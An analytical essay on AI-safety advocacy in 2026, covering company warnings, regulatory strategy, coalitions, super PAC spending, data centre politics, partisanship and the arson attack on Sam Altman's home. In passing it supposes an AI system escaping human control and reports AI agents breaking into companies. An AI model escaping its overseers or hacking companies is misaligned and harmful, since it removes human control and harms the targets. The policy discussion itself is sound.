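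A warning can also be both sincere and useful to the company. OpenAI's founding emails are unusually good evidence of this because nobody wrote them for customers. Altman's private fear of leaving AI to Google matched what he was writing in public. But Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and Altman was pleased that DeepMind could not match OpenAI's appeal to people who wanted to "do the right thing". Altman also planned to delay publishing a letter about regulation until the new organisation was under way.

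It therefore makes more sense to ask how much weight a company's warning deserves than whether it is marketing. A warning deserves more weight if the company gives something up by making it, such as a release date or a contract. In August 2026 Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that it would be irresponsible not to talk about it. She may well have meant it, but Google gave up very little when she said it.

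What the company asks for also matters. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that Hassabis wants a US standards body for frontier developers similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. This body would supervise Google's own models, which counts in Hassabis's favour. If Google and its largest rivals wrote standards that only they could afford to meet, the proposal would look more like an attempt to keep out competitors.

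Another test is whether the people giving the warnings are consistent. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes executives for writing about the danger on their blogs and then saying something different to Congress. It also argues that AI companies routinely play the danger down, which they would have no reason to do if fear sold their products. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was also developing AI, called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016. Musk does badly on the consistency test. The judge in his case remarked that "despite these risks" he was building a company in exactly the same field.

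None of these tests shows whether a warning is true. A company could exaggerate to raise money and happen to be right, and a researcher could give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. Listeners who distrust the companies can look instead at what independent scientists say and what the models have done.

### Rules that miss the gravest risk

Campaigners who want to prevent extinction sometimes ask for rules against jailbreaks or AI-assisted bioweapons without mentioning extinction, hoping to slow AI down or to make stricter rules easier to pass later. Samin's main argument in the 2023 post was that this could make a catastrophe harder to prevent.

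In Samin's example, legislators require companies to stop jailbreaks and to keep dangerous biological information out of their models. OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks, and Anthropic sells a service that removes such information from training data. Both companies now comply, so they keep building more powerful systems. The rules delay a catastrophe but don't prevent it, because one of these systems eventually escapes human control.

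Campaigners would then have to go back to the legislators and ask for more. The legislators would have to keep listening after passing the law, accept that there was a second, much worse danger, and forgive the campaigners for not mentioning it earlier. People who had agreed to wait for the economic benefits until the companies fixed jailbreaks would learn that they had to keep waiting for an unrelated reason. Companies that had spent heavily on compliance would oppose the campaigners.

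For example, the British AI minister claimed that copyright law already helps to ban superintelligence. Parliament did not write that law to prevent extinction, but it gave the minister a reason not to pass a new one.

Samin also worried about campaigners who talk about subjects they don't understand. One group's web page claimed that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. Samin thought a security expert would object that defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, and that criminals have little reason to shut down the internet. After talking to Samin, the group changed the page. AI agents have since broken into several companies, so the group was right to worry about hacking. But a policymaker who had checked the original claim with an expert in 2023 might have stopped listening to the group.

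Commenters under the post defended imperfect rules. One argued that they would at least establish AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight, and compared two strategies using invented numbers. In the example, there is an 80% chance that AI advances gradually enough for governments to learn from accidents. The first strategy has a 50% chance of preventing catastrophe if AI advances gradually and none if it doesn't, while the second has a 5% chance either way. The first therefore has a 40% chance of working overall (0.8 × 0.5), and would be better than the second as long as the chance of gradual progress was above 10%.

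The example depends even more on the 50%. Samin thinks that rules aimed at other problems would do very little to prevent extinction, however gradually AI advanced. If such rules also had a 5% chance of success in the gradual case, the first strategy would work only 4% of the time and the second would be slightly better. The events of 2026 partly support the commenter, because AI agents broke into companies before anyone permanently lost control of them, and governments had time to react. But those events don't show that rules aimed at other problems would have worked.

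Samin later changed position after talking to people who work in policy, writing that it might be fine to use other risks to get a meeting and then bring up extinction as well, and that it often helps to start with a proposed bill. The policy people also confirmed some of Samin's fears, including that an uncoordinated approach to policymakers can ruin another group's work. A later note says that Samin's views had changed further and that the post no longer fully represented them, but it doesn't explain how they changed. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin still thinks it very important that the public learn about the danger. So the original post is best read as a list of things to check before supporting a bill.

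The concern persists. *The bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 forum post, argues for more advocacy and says that policymakers "are still worried about the wrong risks".

### Coalitions between people with different fears

Campaigners who ask only for rules against extinction may not have enough allies to pass anything. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, argue that people who fear a catastrophe and people who care about present harms, such as surveillance and discrimination, have helped industry lobbyists by fighting each other. Those focused on present harms dismiss existential fears as hype, while many who fear a catastrophe treat present harms as trivial by comparison. Opponents of regulation don't distinguish between the two groups. A manifesto popular with Silicon Valley investors listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics"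 under the heading "The Enemy".

Arnold and Toner name several policies that both groups could support for their own reasons:

| Policy | Example of use against present harms | Example of use against catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in government | Enforcing rules on discrimination | Checking developers' claims about new models |
| Better ways to measure AI | Comparing systems' error rates | Detecting dangerous abilities |
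| Independent audits | Checking systems that public agencies buy | Checking safety tests at frontier developers |
| A public system for tracking incidents | Finding products that harm users | Finding break-ins and near misses |
| Disclosure of training data and test results | Showing where bias comes from | Giving governments early warning |
| Clear liability for harm | Compensating victims | Making carelessness expensive |

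They would give auditors real power, for example by requiring certification for some AI systems that federal agencies buy, and by creating a public body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States has for financial auditing. The White House's December deadline for hiring external auditors is a step towards this, but it came from an administration alarmed by AI's hacking abilities, so it is little evidence that coalitions work.

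None of the six policies would by itself stop a company from building superintelligence. Liability is especially weak against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. But most of the policies would give regulators information and staff they would also need to enforce a stricter law. This makes them safer, by Samin's standards, than a rule that lets companies build whatever they like once they have fixed jailbreaks.

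Partners can reduce the remaining danger by telling each other and the legislators what they are really worried about. They can also ask for a clause that requires the regulator to review the law when models reach a specified ability, such as doing AI research without people. Legislators would then have agreed in advance that the first rules might not be enough.

### Signs to watch

Campaigners can look for both kinds of backfire by recording who quotes their warnings and what those people ask for. In September 2026 Representative Lori Trahan cited the resignations of safety researchers to support the FRONTIER Act, which would create oversight of advanced models. Sacks used the same warning to demand a halt to Anthropic's share sale. Trahan's request would apply to the whole industry, while Sacks's would mainly hurt Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the government.

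It would be a bad sign if defence ministries, investors or recruiters for AI companies began quoting the warnings with approval, and a worse one if they cited the warnings to ask for larger data centres or a national project to build superintelligence. The campaign should check whether they had asked for the same thing before the warning came out, because a ministry that already wanted a data centre may simply have found a new argument for it.

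What governments do after a campaign matters more than what the campaign asked for, so the campaign should look at the next budget. Money for a testing institute may lower the risk, while money for training more capable models probably raises it. When a government funds both, the amounts matter. If the testing institute gets $20 million and a military programme to build frontier models gets $2 billion, officials have mostly taken the warnings to mean that AI is powerful.

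New limits need the same scrutiny. The campaign should ask whether a company that followed every rule could still build a system that nobody can control, and whether the rules apply to the government's own projects. A law that restricts private companies but exempts the military may move the most dangerous work where outsiders can't inspect it.

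## Checking whether campaigning creates opposition, party division or violence

A campaign for the right rules can still make them harder to pass. Companies may spend money to defeat the campaign's allies, or one party may adopt the cause and drive the other away. In the worst case, someone who hears that a few executives are about to kill everyone may attack one of them. In 2026 AI investors spent heavily on elections, Democrats campaigned against data centres, and attackers targeted Sam Altman's home. It is much less clear how much of this was caused by campaigns about AI risk.

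### The argument over a mass movement

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht argued that deliberately building a mass movement would put at risk two advantages that people worried about AI had: much of the public already supported regulation, and officials found their experts credible.

Leicht's first concern is that public support would look manufactured. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill. Leicht thinks they did so because they believed voters really opposed the ban. If safety groups had spent the previous months organising those voters, the ban's supporters could have traced the phone calls back to the groups' donors. Senators who hear from 5,000 people care less about those people's votes than about what they can infer about other voters, and they can infer little if a campaign recruited the callers.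 Officials might then also doubt people who called unprompted.

Opponents look for links between campaign groups and donors. Within days, the Daily Wire connected the groups that shared Jacob Coxon's post to one donor. Organised pressure can still work. In the Michigan experiment on the anti-bullying bill, legislators changed their votes after constituents called, even though someone had to arrange the calls. But that bill had no rich opponents to point out who was behind the calls.

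Leicht also doubts that a movement could keep asking for the right things, because useful AI policies change often. Large groups rally around a simple demand, and members can feel betrayed when leaders change it. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around a fixed limit on training computation, would now be fighting for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can measure extinction risk that way, so members can't easily tell whether a new demand is an improvement. Most recruits would join because of concerns about jobs or electricity, or because they dislike technology companies, and they might in time take over the movement.

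He would prefer several narrow groups. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Artists could campaign on copyright and unions on jobs. Each group could honestly claim to speak for its members, and a scandal in one would do less damage to the others.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* replied in April 2026 that many people are already angry about AI. It argued that if nobody gives them a way to act politically, lobbyists and populists will decide what happens to that anger, and a few people may turn to violence. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* makes a similar case, and complains that almost no major safety organisation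 had tried activism or coalition-building.

The popular AI safety movement that both sides were arguing about barely existed. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. When *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* appeared, only a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a march on Washington named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The movement that did become popular that year opposed data centres, and safety groups didn't build it. Leicht had predicted that local grievances would crowd out concern about extinction, and they did, though without taking over an existing movement. McCoy can reply that politicians listened to the people who turned up.

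History doesn't settle the argument either, because people remember the movements that won, so a list of famous movements makes success look more common than it is. Miller, who defends the protest group PauseAI, relies on such a list when he answers doubts about the environmental movement's record by citing the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement. Miller argues more convincingly that doing without a movement is also risky. In *Transformer*'s overview, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, many people doubted that striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and researchers who fear extinction could agree on a single goal.

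Leicht's advice seems right for an organisation that relies mainly on private access to officials, because one bad slogan could endanger that access. It is less convincing for a group that has no such access.

### When a radical fringe helps

The radical flank effect is the influence that a movement's extreme members have on its moderates. For example, if some protesters blockade an AI company's office, an official may become more receptive to someone who only wants incident reports, which is a positive effect. The effect is negative if the official instead decides that everyone worried about AI is like the protesters.

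Studies of other movements suggest that radical groups can increase support for moderate ones. Herbert Haines showed in 1984 that donations to moderate civil rights organisations rose in the 1960s as more radical groups became active. In two experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), with 2,772 participants, people supported a moderate faction more when the same movement also had a radical one. Radical tactics produced this effect, but extreme demands alone did not. Social Change Lab, the British group that tested messages about AI, surveyed people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway in 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation. The survey had no control group, so other news could explain some of the change.

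Violence appears more harmful when studies measure election results. Omar Wasow (2020) compared American counties near to and far from Black-led protests in the 1960s. Peaceful protests nearby moved white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans. This is consistent with the experiments, because people can think better of a moderate group by comparison and still vote for the candidate who promises order.

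Leicht accepts that a radical flank can help, but only if people can clearly tell the moderates from the radicals. He doubts they could in this case, because few people outside the field know which groups are which, and the groups often share donors. The experiments also suggest that MIRI's extreme demand for a worldwide shutdown wouldn't do much by itself to make milder groups look reasonable, since MIRI's tactics are limited to books and briefings.

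Nobody seems to have tested whether a disruptive AI protest reduces support for a moderate group that shares a donor with the protesters, though the test would be simple. Researchers could show some participants a news story about a disruptive protest at an AI company and others an unrelated story, then ask everyone how much they support a named moderate group. Half of those who read about the protest could also be told that the protesters and the moderate group share a donor. If support fell only among those told about the donor, it would be worth funding the two organizations separately.

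### What the election money did

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that backs Republicans and another that backs Democrats.

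Public First also depends on money from an AI company. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced a second donation of $20 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, for a total of $40 million. Anthropic says the nonprofit can't use this money to influence elections. This restriction has a limited effect, because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on educational work and ask other donors to fund election work. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the super PAC network $1 million.

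AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on election spending. Much less had reached actual races. A tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found $79 million spent across 68 seats. Filings may also not show the full path of the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

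Campaigns for regulation probably helped provoke Leading the Future, since investors have little reason to fight rules that nobody is proposing. But the investors were also copying a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to support allies and oppose critics in both parties. AI investors would probably have done the same as soon as any serious bill appeared, whoever had asked for it. A campaign could avoid this kind of opposition only by not seeking binding rules.

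### Alex Bores's defeat

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

Bores lost after the industry spent against him, but his supporters spent more. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him, which together is slightly more than Sledge's total. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. So the result doesn't show that voters in the district objected to regulating AI, or that money decided the race.

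Legislators thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could still be frightened if they notice only that a previous sponsor faced $8.1 million in hostile spending and lost. Campaigners can ask those who decline to sponsor a bill why, though few will admit that fear was the reason.

In an interview with The Intercept, quoted by Bot Mutiny, Bores later argued that all this money had made AI a more prominent issue. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) offers some support. A quarter of the $80 million had come in during the previous ten days, around the time of the primary, and the organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. But a defeated candidate and a group raising money both have reason to make this claim, and donors are a small and unusual part of the public. No poll seems to have measured what voters in the district thought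 about AI before and after the advertisements. About two thirds of the spending came from the side that wanted more regulation, so if the spending did make AI more prominent, Public First may have contributed more than Leading the Future.

### The general election

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the summer. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

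A super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto industry's main super PAC advertised a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The success rate in competitive races is therefore a better measure for judging AI networks on either side.

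Nearly every Republican backed by AI money did badly in the contested races. The spending figures in the table come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), except for South Carolina, where trackers' figures differ.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
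| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; $612,000 against her from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
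| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The candidates' party explains these results better than their backers do, although Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. Public First got the result it wanted in Colorado, where it opposed a Republican, but not in Alabama, where it had backed one. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night, so a network that had picked Democrats at random would have appeared successful.

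The industry lost some of its power to frighten people. Even Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and its donors can easily give more before 2028.

### Data centres, electricity bills and AI safety

Data centres were a much bigger issue in the elections than AI safety. Voters supported limits on them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That is far more than the AI super PACs spent on all their races. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won the governorships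 of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had also taken a hard line on data centres.

People who oppose data centres mostly have local reasons. In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts asked 1,000 American adults about data centres in their communities, and 65% were opposed. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, such as the water supply, and 15% mentioned quality of life, such as noise. Building the data centre in another state would satisfy people with these concerns without doing anything about superintelligence.

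Whether data centres decided the elections is also uncertain. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), the researchers suggest only that Republicans' ties to the industry may have contributed. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists other causes: high prices, the war with Iran, and the usual swing against the president's party. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records favourable to AI. This would be evidence that those records contributed to their defeats only if the Republicans who kept their seats had less favourable records, and Newsweek doesn't report whether they did.

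Campaigners therefore can't claim the elections as a mandate for AI safety. It is also hard to blame them for the anger at AI companies, because most of that anger would exist even if nobody had mentioned extinction. Pollsters could test how much of the opposition to data centres is about local effects by asking voters who dislike them whether they would still object if their bills didn't rise and the site were far away.

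### Whether AI will divide the parties

Climate change shows that a concern shared by both parties can become partisan within about a decade. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, campaigned on fighting the greenhouse effect. In the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. Ten years later, Democrats were far more likely to say so.

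Researchers disagree about why Republicans and Democrats became divided over climate change. A common explanation is that fossil fuel companies funded efforts to cast doubt on climate science, and conservative politicians and media spread that doubt. Merkley and Stecula (2021) examined decades of news coverage and put more weight on Republican voters reacting against Democratic politicians who were prominent on the issue. Campbell and Kay (2014) found that Republicans were more willing to accept climate science when the proposed solution was free-market technology than when it was regulation.

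These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different advice. If industry money caused the party division, campaigners could have done little except expose the funding. If the cause was who delivered the message, a campaign should avoid having all the best-known people warning about AI come from one party. If the cause was the proposed solutions, a campaign should look for a remedy that conservatives like, such as making companies liable for the harm they cause.

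AI safety has not yet divided politicians in this way. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. In the Massachusetts survey, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed local data centres. So even on the most partisan issue, most of the Republicans surveyed disagreed with the typical position of Republicans in Congress.

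The elections may widen the gap between the parties. Democrats have just won while attacking data centres, which gives them a reason to attack AI more generally and Republicans a reason to defend it. *The current AI strategic landscape* warns that AI is "almost inevitably" becoming an issue of left against right, and sees the same contest as over climate, with the public and experts on one side and companies and governments on the other. A commenter under *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* thinks the real mistake was avoiding the left, because people who distrusted commercial motives might not have gone to work for AI companies. A reader replying in Transformer argues that a purely left-wing movement won't influence a right-wing administration.

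That reader is right about federal law in the next two years. President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so Democrats can't pass a law on frontier AI by themselves unless he accepts it. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the group started the project in July to win over Republicans and conservatives. The project is a sensible use of money, but a conservative campaign paid for by Anthropic's partner is also the kind Leicht warned would look manufactured.

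### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Within 48 hours they arrested two other people over a shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to the first suspect. This account comes from an article Transformer published later that month.

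The evidence about motive concerns only the first suspect. Earlier in the year he wrote online about death, destiny and existential risk from AI. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Over about two years he reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, under a name taken from the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. If he did throw the bottle, fear of AI very probably influenced his choice of target. The reports don't show which book, article or person persuaded him, or whether he would have attacked somebody else if he had never read about AI. No motive has been reported for the shooting, and it may not have been the same.

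PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in the field also quickly condemned it. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

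Some people outside the field celebrated the attack on social media, much as others had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in December 2024. Fear of human extinction played no part in that earlier reaction, so hatred of rich executives can evidently produce such reactions without it. A few jokes on Instagram are also poor evidence of what most people think.

The Argument's poll implies that tens of millions of American voters think AI is likely to cause extinction. Hardly any of them have attacked anyone, so the belief is almost useless for predicting who will be violent. Warnings of extinction could still cause some attacks, because a tiny effect on each listener can matter when there are so many listeners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning reaches 50 million people and leads one in every 25 million to commit an attack that they otherwise wouldn't have. It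 would cause two attacks, and no survey or experiment could detect the effect.

Police and company security staff could find better evidence in records of threats. If warnings provoke violence, threats against AI executives should have risen more after Coxon's post in September than threats against executives in other unpopular industries. An investigation of the suspect could also show whether he had grievances or violent plans before he became interested in AI.

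Transformer argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a coalition that could turn fear into political action. It points to climate activism, in which decades of warnings about a global threat have led to few attacks on oil executives. The comparison suggests that frightening messages don't reliably lead to attacks on people, although some radical environmentalists committed arson and sabotage. The suspect's case fits Transformer's argument poorly, because he had found a lawful campaign group and, according to police, this didn't stop him. A larger movement might have given him more to do, but it would also have had more members like him to watch for.

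### Early signs and possible changes

Each of these problems tends to show itself before it becomes serious, though each early sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Problem | Early sign | Other explanation to check | What the campaign can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support looks manufactured | Legislators' staff ask who paid for the calls | An opponent suggested the question | Name the donors first, and let supporters write in their own words |
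| Moderates get blamed for radicals | Officials ask researchers to defend a protest | They are curious about it | Separate the groups' names, staff and money, and disagree in public |
| Opponents frighten allies | Likely sponsors drop out without criticising the bill | They dislike it but are polite | Find several sponsors in both parties, so that there is no single target |
| The parties divide | The gap between them grows on an unchanged question | Chance, or the parties dividing on everything | Try other speakers or another remedy |
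| Someone may turn violent | A member shares home addresses or says that only force is left | A tasteless joke | Tell the police about threats, and remove the messages after saving a copy |

Party division is the easiest of these to measure, but it requires large samples. With 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans in each survey, the gap between the parties has a margin of error of about six points, and a change in the gap between surveys has a margin of about nine. A four-point increase in the gap is therefore too small to justify replacing a campaign's spokesman without another survey. The campaign can learn more from an experiment in which everyone reads the same message, randomly attributed to a Democrat, a Republican or a scientist. If Republicans reject the message only when it is attributed to a Democrat, the campaign can keep the message and choose a different spokesman.

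A campaign should prepare for violence before statistics about it are available. It should decide in advance who reads its public chat server, who calls the police and who speaks to journalists, because volunteers will otherwise have to work this out during an incident. Protesters should stay away from executives' homes. Speakers can say that a company is endangering everyone without calling its staff murderers. When they mention force, as Yudkowsky has in discussing how governments might enforce a treaty, they should say explicitly that they mean governments acting under law.

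A speaker can do all this without understating the danger. But somebody who has just heard that AI may kill their children will want to know what to do, so the speaker should have an answer ready that takes less than a minute, such as the name of the listener's representative and the number of a bill.
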